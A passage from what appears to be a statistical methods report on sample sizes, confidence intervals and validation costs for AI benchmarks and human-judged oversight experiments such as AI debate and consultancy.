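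When an AI model does the grading, the choice of grader matters too. In Messing's analyses of safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones, so the intervals should have been about two to three times as wide. (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Messing's range as 40% to 60%, probably from an earlier version.) In the safety data, the choice among three AI graders accounted for 44% of the variance, and adding questions does not reduce that part. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one AI judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the target value (the average over all the judges and prompts tested) only 78% of the time, because more data had made them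 narrower but left them centred on one judge's results.

Kaplan reached a different conclusion in a study of whether further training makes a model less safe. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the AI grader, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have. Kaplan's and Messing's findings are compatible because they concern different claims. Kaplan used the same grader before and after each change to the model, so any constant bias in the grader cancelled out. Messing's corrected standard errors allow for a new choice of grader, which makes them too wide for anyone interested only in the graders already tested. To show that debate helps one particular AI judge, a study therefore mainly needs many questions. It also needs several judges if the claim is about AI judges in general.

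### Questions from the same source

The design effect, used earlier to measure the information lost when one person supplies many answers, also applies to questions that share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across tests of 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points across tests with ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, the usual 95% interval was about as wide as in the first but contained the true score only 51% of the time.

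Software tasks from the same repository are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much statistical information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Choosing repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by three to four points, because the mix of tasks no longer matched the full benchmark.

Researchers can correct for shared sources afterwards by treating each source, rather than each question, as the independent unit. On the reading test where this correction tripled Miller's standard error, 9,622 questions about 588 passages gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent questions. But the correction fails when there are very few sources. With two repositories, Qiu's nominal 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time, because two repositories are too few to estimate reliably how much repositories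 differ. Results from earlier systems can supply the missing information. Qiu used ten previous SWE-bench submissions to predict, usually within 3%, how much precision a typical new system's score would lose when its tasks came from two or more repositories.

In an expert-written dataset, the shared source may be an author or a narrow specialty. If 20 authors write ten questions each, and results on questions by the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 200 questions provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the *differences* in the two methods' results. The effective number of questions therefore falls when an author's questions consistently suit one method, but not when both methods fail them. Other researchers can check for this only if the dataset identifies each question's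 author, even by an anonymous label.

### Very small tests

The formulas so far rely on the normal approximation, which treats an average of many answers as if it followed a bell curve. The approximation fails for small samples, most obviously when a model gets everything right. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 84% to 100%.

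Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests to see how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which were accurate at every test size they tried. The error at 100 questions is small compared with the error that shared sources can cause, but the better methods are just as easy to use, so there is no reason to accept it.

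In a paired comparison, the relevant sample size is the number of questions that exactly one method gets right. If two methods answer 50 questions and only five are of this kind, even a 5–0 result is not significant (*p* = 0.06). With ten such questions, one method has to win at least nine for the difference to be significant.

Some developers shrink large tests to save time and money. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, checked whether small subsets rank pairs of models in the same order as the full test. They counted a ranking as reliable if it matched the full test at least 80% of the time. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no method of choosing the questions could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51% of pairs among 32 models of similar size were too close to rank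 reliably.

Careful selection helped with very small subsets, but with about 250 or more questions, random selection did about as well, and every method could rank models roughly two points apart. The table's minimum detectable effect for 250 shared questions is larger, about 8 points, because it uses a stricter standard. Getting a statistically significant result 80% of the time requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, whereas getting the order right 80% of the time requires only about 0.84. Getting the order right that often may be enough for a team choosing which of two debate prompts to develop further, but claiming in a paper that one is better requires a statistically significant result.

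### Many comparisons at once

A leaderboard of nine models has 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one appearing significant at the 5% level would be 84%. Comparisons that share a model are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 5%. Holm's procedure corrects for the number of comparisons by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 36, the next smallest by 35 and so on.

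The paper presenting *evalci* applied this correction to nine models' published MMLU scores. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant: those of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with *p*-values of about 0.02 or 0.03.

The paper explains that three out of eight is an upper bound, because the models' answers to individual questions were not public and the analysis had to treat the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. If Wang's rule holds for these models, a paired test would have standard errors about 30% smaller, and all three gaps would probably be significant even after correction. The result therefore supports publishing answers to individual questions more strongly than it supports the claim that a third of leaderboard ranks are meaningless.

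Researchers can allow for multiple comparisons when planning a study by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which is slightly stricter than Holm's procedure. The six comparisons among four oversight methods take about 1.5 times as many questions as a single comparison, and the 36 comparisons among nine methods take about twice as many as a single comparison. The count should include comparisons that a team ran but did not report, such as tests of debate prompts that it abandoned.

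### What wrong answer keys cost

If neither method ever matches a wrong key, both score zero on the questions that have one. When a share *w* of the keys is wrong, the measured difference is 1 − *w* times the true one. A true gain of 10 points shrinks to 8.5 if 15% of keys are wrong and to 7.1 if 29% are, the range of disagreement rates that audits of Humanity's Last Exam found. If the standard error stays the same, the number of questions needed grows by a factor of

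1/(1 − *w*)²

which is 1.4 at 15% and 2.0 at 29%.

This is about right for methods that answer separate sets of questions with 60% accuracy. A paired comparison loses less, because both methods are marked wrong on the questions with wrong keys. Those questions drop out of the comparison and add no noise, so the factor is only 1/(1 − *w*), or 1.2 and 1.4.

Oversight experiments can lose far more, because the judge often chooses between two answers. If the key has them reversed, a judge who picks the wrong answer gets the point that should go to one who picks the right answer. Suppose debate raises a judge's true accuracy from 60% to 70%. With 15% of keys reversed, measured accuracy rises from 57% to 64%, a gain of 7 points. With 29% reversed, the gain is 4.2 points. The difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*w*, where *w* is the share of keys reversed, but the judge's verdicts with and without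 debate still differ as often as before. Even a paired comparison therefore needs 2.0 times as many questions at 15% and 5.7 times as many at 29%. The 198 questions that could detect a gain of 8.9 points with perfect keys could then detect only gains of about 13 and 21 points.

These calculations assume that errors in the answer key affect both methods equally. If an error reflects a common misconception, a method that leads the judge to the same wrong answer will gain points for it. Such errors can reverse the ranking of two methods, and adding more questions from the same source will not correct this.

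### Precise estimates from biased questions

Adding questions does not reduce selection bias, so a large study can produce a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose debate would add 5 points to an AI judge's accuracy on the problems it will face in practice, but adds 10 on questions that passed a filter. Under the table's assumptions, a 95% interval from 198 filtered questions contains the true 5-point gain about 64% of the time. With 1,000 questions this falls to about 5%, and with 2,500 it is practically zero, even though the larger studies are more likely to detect that debate helps.

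Corrections for related questions, repeated answers or multiple comparisons do not account for kinds of questions missing from the dataset, because they describe variation only among the kinds it contains. Messing makes the same point about a test of toxic language that omits coded hate speech, whose results would be precise but incomplete.

Comparing two methods on the same questions removes a bias only if the bias affects both equally. If removing questions that models answer correctly lowers both scores by 20 points, the difference between the scores doesn't change. But the bias remains if one of the two is a model that was used to filter the questions, or if a method's benefit depends on difficulty. If debate helps most on moderately difficult questions and very little on the hardest, a test made only of questions that every leading model got wrong will understate debate's value, however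 many questions it has.

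## How many people an oversight experiment needs

Experiments with human judges need a sample of questions and a sample of people, and a large sample of one cannot make up for a small sample of the other. If 1,000 people each judge the same two debates, researchers learn a lot about those debates but very little about debate in general. With only two people judging 500 debates each, one unusually trusting judge can decide the result.

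### Why judgements are not people

In the simplest human trial, two groups use different methods and each person gives one judgement. For 80% power, the trial needs

people per group = 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

where *p* is the average accuracy of the two groups, *δ* is the true difference between them and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Near 60% accuracy, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 380 people per group, a 5-point difference takes 1,500 and a 3-point difference takes 4,200. None of the trials described below had even 380.

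Researchers usually ask each person several questions instead, since another question costs less than another recruit. But someone who trusts the AI on one question tends to trust it on the next, so extra answers from the same person add less statistical power than answers from new people. The design effect that applies to validators therefore applies to judges too. The table gives the minimum detectable effect in percentage points, assuming 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person.

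| People per group | 1 question each | 4 questions each | 48 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 15 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 19 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 14 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| 380 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,500 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 4,200 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

With 100 people per group, even unlimited questions would not bring the figure below 4.3 points. The table also treats the questions as fixed, so it shows how well a trial can compare two methods on the questions it used, not on new ones.

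Ignoring the correlation leads to false positives as well as overconfident planning. Suppose 20 people per group answer 48 questions each, the two methods are equally good, and an analyst treats the 960 answers in each group as independent. With the same correlation of 0.05, the analyst will find a "significant" difference about 28% of the time instead of 5%. A simple remedy is to calculate one score per person and compare those scores between groups.

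An experiment needs far fewer people if each person judges the same question before and after a debate, because each person serves as their own comparison. If a quarter of people switch between a right and a wrong answer, about 190 people are enough to detect a 10-point gain in accuracy, compared with 760 in two separate groups. However, people may also improve because they thought about the question for longer. A group that spends the same time on something else can show how much of the gain comes from the extra thinking time.

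### Planning a trial by simulation

The formula no longer suffices when people answer several questions, questions differ in difficulty and the method helps more on some than on others. Researchers can instead invent data with these features and count how often the planned analysis succeeds:

1. Fix the design: the number of people per group, the number of questions per person, and whether both groups see the same questions.
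2. Choose the accuracy without the method and the smallest improvement worth detecting, for example 60% and 5 points.
3. Give each imaginary person a skill and each question a difficulty, drawn at random from spreads seen in a pilot or an earlier trial. Let the size of the improvement vary between people and between questions.
4. Combine these into each person's chance of answering each question correctly, and draw a right or wrong answer with that chance.
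5. Run the planned analysis on the invented answers and record whether the difference is significant.
6. Repeat from step 3 a few thousand times. The share of runs with a significant difference is the power.

If the power is too low, the researchers change the design and run the simulation again. They should also simulate the experiment with the improvement set to zero. The analysis should then find a significant difference in about 5% of runs. A much higher figure means that the analysis is treating related answers as independent.

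The result depends heavily on the spreads in step 3, which researchers often have to guess before the first trial.

### Helping people to judge an AI's answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested two simple ways of helping people decide whether an AI system's answer was right. The two-option questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

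In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, one per subject. For each question, they gave their own guess, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat and then gave a final answer. Half of them also read two arguments by the model before the chat, one for each option. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% (95% interval 68% to 74%), which was significantly below the 75% the model achieved alone (*p* = .007).

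Recchia and colleagues had chosen the sample size for this comparison with the model, and the trial was less suited to testing whether the arguments helped. People who read the arguments scored 73% and those who didn't scored 69%. Based on the published intervals, the difference could be anywhere from about 2 points worse to 10 points better. The minimum detectable effect was about 9 points. The lack of a significant overall benefit is therefore weak evidence that the arguments were useless.

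The second experiment was much more precise. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through the same 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants stated their initial confidence, read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI tools. One group, which also received a list of points to check that GPT-4 had written, scored 73%, and the control group scored 74%.

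A simulation run before the experiment indicated that 106 people would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8 points, or four more correct answers out of 48. This implies a standard deviation of about 13 points in people's scores. The actual standard deviations were 6 points with the list and 4 without. With about 53 people per group, the standard error of the difference was therefore 1 point and the minimum detectable effect about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 points worse to 1 point better, which rules out any sizeable benefit from these lists on these questions.

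The results were precise partly because people deferred to GPT-4. Anyone who accepted all of its answers would score exactly 75%, and the scores bunched around that figure more tightly than they would by chance if people had answered 48 equally hard questions independently. The experiment is good evidence that the lists did not stop people from deferring, but a better list might have. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help a non-expert's research.

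It is less clear how far the result extends to other questions. In Recchia and colleagues' statistical model, the questions varied about three times as much as the people. Both groups answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty cancel out, but variation in how much the list helps on each question does not. If the list's effect had a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the minimum detectable effect would be about 5 points instead of 3 when generalizing to similar questions.

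The experiment also shows how the treatment of repeated answers can change a conclusion. Besides accuracy, the team measured how much participants' confidence in the correct answer rose, on a logarithmic scale. In a test using one number per person, confidence rose by 0.17 less with the list, which was not significant (*p* = .09). In a planned secondary model using every answer, the gap was 0.16 and significant (*p* = .010). The estimates are nearly identical, but the standard error was about 0.09 in the first analysis and 0.06 in the second. The second analysis accounted for differences in people's starting confidence but not in how much they improved, so it probably overstated the evidence that the lists did harm.

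### Two waves and ten people without AI

Recchia and colleagues recruited the freelancers in two waves and changed the instructions and incentives between them. The 67 people in the first wave had to spend any time left over checking the AI's remaining claims. The 39 in the second could stop once they had reached a conclusion, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. In the first wave, the group with the list did worse than the control group (72% against 74%, *p* = .027). In the second wave, it did slightly better (75% against 74%, *p* = .54).

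The list's effect was significant in one wave but not the other, which does not show that bonuses removed the harm, or even that the waves differed. The effect changed by about 3 points between waves, with a standard error of about 2, so chance could easily explain the change. In the second wave, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. The separate analyses by wave were also exploratory. Because the team changed several things at once, even a clear difference would not have shown which change mattered.

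Ten more people did the same work with web searches but no AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the two main groups, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than almost all of those 106.

The spread in people's scores is enough to explain these results. The ten had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the best of them should score around 90%. The best of 106 people with a standard deviation of 5 points should score around 87%. The spread also suggests that seeing the AI's answer pulled weak researchers' scores up towards 75% and strong ones' down. It implies a correlation of about 0.05 between one person's answers, which is the value assumed in the table above.

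Ten unassisted people are too few to show whether AI answers helped on average. The 95% interval for their mean runs from about 64% to 82%, and Recchia and colleagues did not randomize them along with the other participants. A trial to answer this question would need a much larger unassisted group because results vary so much among people who work alone.

### The cases where the AI is wrong

An overseer matters most when the AI is wrong, but those cases are the least common in a realistic trial. In the chat experiment, each person saw three questions the model had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly. Only 96 of the 384 judgements in each group were about incorrect answers, so the minimum detectable effect for those cases is about 20 percentage points.

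Recchia and colleagues found that, in these cases, people who had read arguments for both options were right more often than those who had not (*p* < .001). Across both groups, people were right in 72 of the 192 cases, so a *p*-value below .001 implies a gap of at least about 23 percentage points, such as 50% right with the arguments and 25% without.

That would be a large benefit, but the overall scores suggest that people who read the arguments were less accurate when the model was right. If the split was 50% to 25%, the published totals imply a difference of about 3 points. Recchia and colleagues report no such trade-off, but their trial would usually have missed one this small. With these figures, reading the arguments would raise overall accuracy only if the model were wrong on more than about 11% of questions.

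The planned analyses also suggest that the arguments made people more sceptical in general. Chatting with the model multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about three if they had read both arguments and by about five if they had not. The team tested, as planned, whether the arguments made people better at following the model when it was right and resisting it when it was wrong, but the result was not significant (*p* = .48).

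There is also some doubt about what the 72 successes represent. The team classed a question as one the model got wrong if the model had answered it incorrectly before the experiment. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the correct answer when participants talked to it, so they could succeed by believing it. In 40 cases, participants drew contradictions or other useful information out of the model. The remaining 12 included apparent slips and cases where participants learned nothing useful.

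The benefit is a good reason to run another trial, particularly because an earlier study with AI judges found a similar pattern. But the benefit comes from an unplanned analysis of a quarter of the data, and the lists in the web-search experiment produced no similar benefit when the AI was wrong. In that experiment, people became more confident in the AI's answer after 20 minutes of research, even when the answer was wrong.

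The AI's mistakes become even scarcer as AI systems improve. If the AI is wrong on 5% of questions and each person answers four, a trial needs about 1,900 people per group to collect 380 judgements on its mistakes. Researchers can include more questions that the AI gets wrong, as in assigned consultancy, but judges who know this have more reason to distrust the AI than they would in practice.

### Debate with 507 participants

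Carro and colleagues compared debate with assigned consultancy in their October 2026 trial, using Claude Opus 4.5 as both debater and consultant. They report 507 participants in five experiments, although the group sizes in the results add up to 493: 80 for consultancy, 92 for debate, and the rest for debate followed by a different question (89), a group discussion (127) or a discussion with two AI models (105). Each person saw one debate or took part in one consultancy, so repeated answers across debates were not a problem.

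In the main debate experiment, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, 19 people changed from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 changed the other way. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of about .003 for this split, or .028 after Carro and colleagues applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The uncorrected 95% interval for the gain is roughly 7 to 26 percentage points.

The debates seem to have moved people towards the truth. Of the people who were wrong at first, 35% changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. Because the starting score was low, guessing again could also have moved it back towards 50%, but then both groups should have been equally likely to change their answers.

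People changed their minds more often in the consultancy experiment. Of the 80 participants, 16 moved to the right answer and 18 moved away from it, which explains the slight fall in accuracy reported earlier. Their confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a clearly significant change. Because so many people switched, the trial would usually have failed to detect an accuracy gain smaller than about 20 points. The interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 12.

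These results are stronger evidence that debate helped than that it beats consultancy. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with an interval of −6 to 24 points. The debate group started lower, so the difference in gains was larger, at 19 points, with an interval of about 2 to 36. Neither interval is adjusted for the many other comparisons in the study.

The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker still. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the one after it. The paper's introduction presents this as evidence of transfer and gives *p* = 1.0, but that value comes from a test of whether the final 58.4% differed from chance. A rough interval for the 7.9-point gain runs from a loss of 4 points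 to a gain of 20, so the experiment cannot distinguish full transfer from none.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 in each of ten groups defined by method and prior belief. They assumed a "medium" effect, which means the groups' accuracies typically shift by about 12 points when answers are scored right or wrong and accuracy is near 50%. The final sample was more than twice as large, but still too small to detect most of the differences researchers would care about.

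Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, partly by excluding those who failed an attention check after the debate or consultancy. Excluding people at that stage can bias the comparison if more of them fail the check under one method than under the other.

The questions cover only ten topics. In all ten, the true general position is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false one denies it. Anything that makes people more willing to believe in technical achievements would therefore raise their accuracy. A new trial could test this by including technologies that do not exist. The team also wrote the statements without having experts in each field check them.

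### Earlier trials with few judges

Before these studies, the main human evidence for debate came from two trials in which a few people made many judgements. Both used science-fiction stories that the judges had not read.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of a university debating team and six members of the research team, who took turns as debaters and judges. They completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies with human experts. The 10-point advantage for debate mentioned earlier (84% against 74%) was barely significant (*p* = .04), with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 21 points.

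The judges clearly differed in skill, as the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged. The team also introduced consultancy only partway through the study, when the participants had changed somewhat. A model that allowed for differences between judges still gave *p* = .0487, just under the usual .05 threshold. In another 163 sessions with GPT-4 in the expert roles, judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, but there were too few sessions to rule out a 10-point advantage for debate.

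Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that human judges scored 88% when AI systems debated and 78% with consultancy. Their system generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 people as judges and kept the 21 who agreed with other judges and explained their decisions well. The test phase produced 953 judgements on 47 questions. The advantage of debate was significant both when judges only read a transcript (*p* = .001) and when they could question the AI systems (*p* = .048).

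The table lists the main comparisons. The intervals are approximate and are not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The interval for Khan and colleagues assumes that the judgements were independent and spread evenly across four versions of the experiment.

| Trial | Comparison | People judging | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, chat | Arguments for both options or none | 192 | +4 | −2 to +10 |
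| Recchia and colleagues, web search | List of points to check or none | 106 | −1 | −3 to +1 |
| Carro and colleagues | After debate or before | 92 | +16 | +7 to +26 |
| Carro and colleagues | After consultancy or before | 80 | −3 | −17 to +12 |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, human experts | up to 19 | +10 | 0 to +21 |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, AI experts | 21 | +10 | +3 to +17 |

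Khan and colleagues' result makes it less likely that the earlier 10-point advantage was due to chance. But both trials used stories from the same collection, and Khan and colleagues' judges were trained and selected. The evidence therefore covers many judgements but few kinds of question or judge.

The baseline also matters. All three debate trials used assigned consultancy as the baseline, which is easier to beat than open consultancy by a modern frontier model. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy by such a model.

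### Why small trials exaggerate

Significant results from small human trials tend to overstate the true effect, just as those from small sets of questions do. Suppose debate truly adds 5 points to human accuracy, and each person gives one judgement at around 60% accuracy. With 100 people per group, only about 11% of trials would find a significant gain, averaging 17 points, and an occasional trial would find a significant loss. With 380 per group, the average significant gain would be 9 points, and with 1,500 it would be 5.6.

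Carro and colleagues' data allow a partial check because three of their groups saw a debate and then answered the same question again before any discussion. The groups gained 16 points (92 people), 11 points (127 people) and 4 points (105 people). The headline result comes from the group with the largest gain. The 324 people together improved from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with an interval of about 5 to 16.

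The pooled figure is a better estimate than the 16 points in the headline and stronger evidence that debate helped at all. Differences as large as those between the three groups would often arise by chance. Carro and colleagues also report gains of 19 points when they combined judges into groups of three and took a vote, but these votes reused judgements from the same three experiments, so they are not an independent replication.

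Readers cannot correct for exaggeration from one published trial, because the size of the correction depends on the true effect. Pooling similar trials helps if researchers also publish the unsuccessful ones. A new trial should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the first one reported. If researchers plan a trial to detect a 16-point gain and the true gain is 8, they will need four times as many people as they calculated.

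### Preregistration and equivalence tests

In a preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analyses before they collect the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Holm's correction accounts only for the tests that researchers include in it, but readers can check the preregistration for tests that are missing from the paper.

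Recchia and colleagues preregistered both of their experiments. They tested eight hypotheses in the chat experiment, but only three in the web-search experiment, to reduce the risk of false positives. Because of the preregistration, readers can tell that the benefit of arguments when the AI was wrong came from an exploratory analysis, while the related test with *p* = .48 was planned.

A preregistered plan can still be flawed. In the chat experiment, some of the planned statistical models failed to produce usable estimates, and the team had to correct logical errors in the plan. They reported simpler models alongside the planned ones and described the changes. Simulating the data beforehand can reveal such problems, because the planned analysis has to run on every simulated dataset.

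Researchers who want to show that a method makes no important difference need an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. They then run two tests, one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more and one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5, and the researchers can call the methods equivalent within that margin.

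The web-search experiment would pass this test for its own questions, since the 90% interval for the effect of the lists runs from about −3 to 0. The margin would be more convincing if the team had chosen it in advance. Carro and colleagues' argument for transfer would fail the test. It rests partly on similar final scores after the two kinds of debate experiment (57.6% and 58.4%), but their interval for that difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the scores could be close by chance.

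Showing that two methods are equivalent to within 5 points takes about 1,650 people per group with one judgement each, if their true accuracy is equal and near 60%. That is slightly more than the 1,500 needed to detect a 5-point difference. A trial with 50 or 100 people per group and a few questions each is therefore too small to show either that a method adds 5 points or that it makes no practical difference.

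## What expert validation costs and how to divide a budget

A team planning an oversight experiment has to pay for the questions as well as for the people who judge the answers. The question budget includes recruiting experts, writing and validating the questions, settling disputes and, later, auditing the finished set. Few teams publish all of these costs, so estimates of the total usually combine published figures with assumptions.

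### Writing the questions

Humanity's Last Exam awarded its question writers $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The prizes totaled $500,000, or $200 for each of the 2,500 public questions, not counting reviewers' time. At least 1,950 of the public questions won nothing. Their writers worked for the chance of a prize and for co-authorship of the paper, which Phan and colleagues offered to anyone with an accepted question. A less famous test might have to pay for every question.

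Job postings for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, plus $2,000 a month for full-time contributors, according to a LessWrong commenter writing as flying buttress. The commenter estimated that the whole project cost $400,000 to $2 million, but assumed about 1,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the set has 338 problems, down from 350 before an audit that year. At the advertised rates, 350 problems would cost $105,000 to $350,000, excluding monthly pay and staff salaries.

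Buying existing work can be much cheaper. For *Remote Labor Index*, a test of AI agents on freelance projects, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) paid freelancers an average of $41 for each of 550 past work samples, or about $22,600 in total. The final 240 projects represent work originally valued at $143,991. The team spent less than a sixth of that on samples, even though it discarded more than half of them. The $41 does not cover the several rounds of review and cleaning that were also needed.

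Many published prices estimate what the work is worth rather than what anyone paid. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals turn their own work into 1,320 tasks for AI models. At median US wages, doing the average task would cost $391, and doing the full set about $517,000. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the experts as "well compensated" but give no rate, and they think median wages understate the market rate for such experienced people.

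Even the hours are uncertain. For GDPval's 220 public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of 5.0 hours, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34. *Joules-to-GDP* also presents 83 new tasks with a median of 4.0 hours, which is longer than its own estimate for GDPval but shorter than Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate.

### Validation, disputes and audits

Adversarial MedQA's clinicians reported a median of 29 minutes per question, so reviewing 319 questions twice would have taken roughly 300 hours. That would cost $15,000 at about $50 an hour, the rate implied by Patwardhan and colleagues' wage figures, or $46,000 at $150 an hour. The true number of hours is probably higher, because a few slow questions raise the average above the median. In GDPval, the average task took more than twice as long as the median one. But the clinicians also had to critique GPT-4's long answers, and checking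 only the answer key would have been quicker.

Large datasets need many short reviews. Humanity's Last Exam put about 13,000 questions through a first round of review. At ten minutes per review, that round would have taken 2,200 hours with one review per question and 6,500 with three. GDPval's tasks received five reviews each on average. If each review took an hour at $50, the reviews would have cost $330,000, nearly two-thirds of the tasks' estimated value.

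Recruitment adds a fixed cost per expert. GDPval's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. If this takes three paid hours at $50 an hour, it adds about $4 per question for someone who validates 35 questions and $30 for someone who validates five. It is therefore cheaper to rely on a few people, but each person's habits then affect many questions.

The time needed to settle disputes depends on how often experts disagree. Only 32 of the 650 programs in Python650 needed a third opinion. On Adversarial MedQA, at least one clinician's answer didn't match the answer key on 203 of the 319 questions, and giving all 203 a third review would have taken about 100 more hours.

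Errors that validation misses can be expensive to fix later. According to a May 2026 update to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve. If experts spent five hours on each of the 147 faulty problems at $100 an hour, the work would have cost about $74,000, excluding time spent reviewing sound problems.

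The bounty scheme for errors in Humanity's Last Exam ended in March 2025. Scale AI's terms set no fixed price per error and left rewards to the organisers' discretion.

### Grading and participants' time

When experts grade the answers, a team has to pay them again for every new model. For each model, GDPval's graders made nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average and cost $86 at median wages. At that rate, testing one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. If each comparison took one hour, the test would take about 2,000 hours and cost about $94,000. Experts sometimes ranked several models' work together, which would lower the cost per model.

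Evaluating each AI agent on the Remote Labor Index took only about 130 hours of human work. Three people judged each project, spending an average of 11.4 minutes each. The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably, so most verdicts were probably easy. Mazeika and colleagues expect that evaluators may disagree more as AI work becomes more complex. They suggest that more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could then help.

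Participants can cost more than validators. In the web-search trial described earlier, Recchia and colleagues paid each participant $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48, so the 106 participants cost at least $89,000. People in the first wave could earn another $100 for explaining their answers. Those in the second received an extra $20, plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 questions. With about 75% of answers correct, the total comes to between $109,000 and $116,000. This excludes the ten people who worked without AI answers and everyone who prepared the questions.

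The chat experiment was far cheaper, at £18.16 for each of 192 people, or about £3,500 in total. Participants spent roughly 65 minutes on it, but only 29 minutes on the four questions. They spent the rest on a tutorial and reasoning tests.

### More questions or more validators

Suppose a team wants to estimate the average accuracy of experts. It has a budget of *C*, each question costs *q* to write, and each validation costs *v*. With *k* validators per question, it can afford *C*/(*q* + *kv*) questions. As before, *B* is the variance in difficulty between questions and *W* is the variance of answers within a question. Dividing the variance of one question's score, *B* + *W*/*k*, by the number of questions gives

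variance of the average = (*B* + *W*/*k*)(*q* + *kv*)/*C*

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on *k*. One is *Bvk*, which grows with each extra validator because the team can afford fewer questions. The other is *Wq*/*k*, which shrinks because each score becomes less noisy. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

best number of validators per question = √((*W*/*B*) × (*q*/*v*))

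If *W* is 0.16, *B* is 0.08, a question costs $300 and a validation costs $100, the answer is √6, or about 2.4. These variances are close to the estimates for Adversarial MedQA. The table shows what $60,000 would buy.

| Validators per question | Questions | Standard error of average accuracy | Reliability of one question's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 4.0 points | 0.33 |
| 2 | 120 | 3.7 points | 0.50 |
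| 3 | 100 | 3.7 points | 0.60 |
| 5 | 75 | 3.9 points | 0.71 |
| 8 | 54 | 4.3 points | 0.80 |
| 18 | 28 | 5.6 points | 0.90 |

Two and three validators do equally well, and a team that guesses the variances slightly wrong loses little. The ratio of the costs matters more. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated answers from an AI model, and notes that one answer per question is best when new questions cost nothing extra. Adversarial MedQA is close to this case because its questions came from an existing exam. Its 638 reviews gave a standard error of about 2.3 points. One review each of 638 similar questions would have given 2.0, but the team could not have compared two clinicians' answers to the same question.

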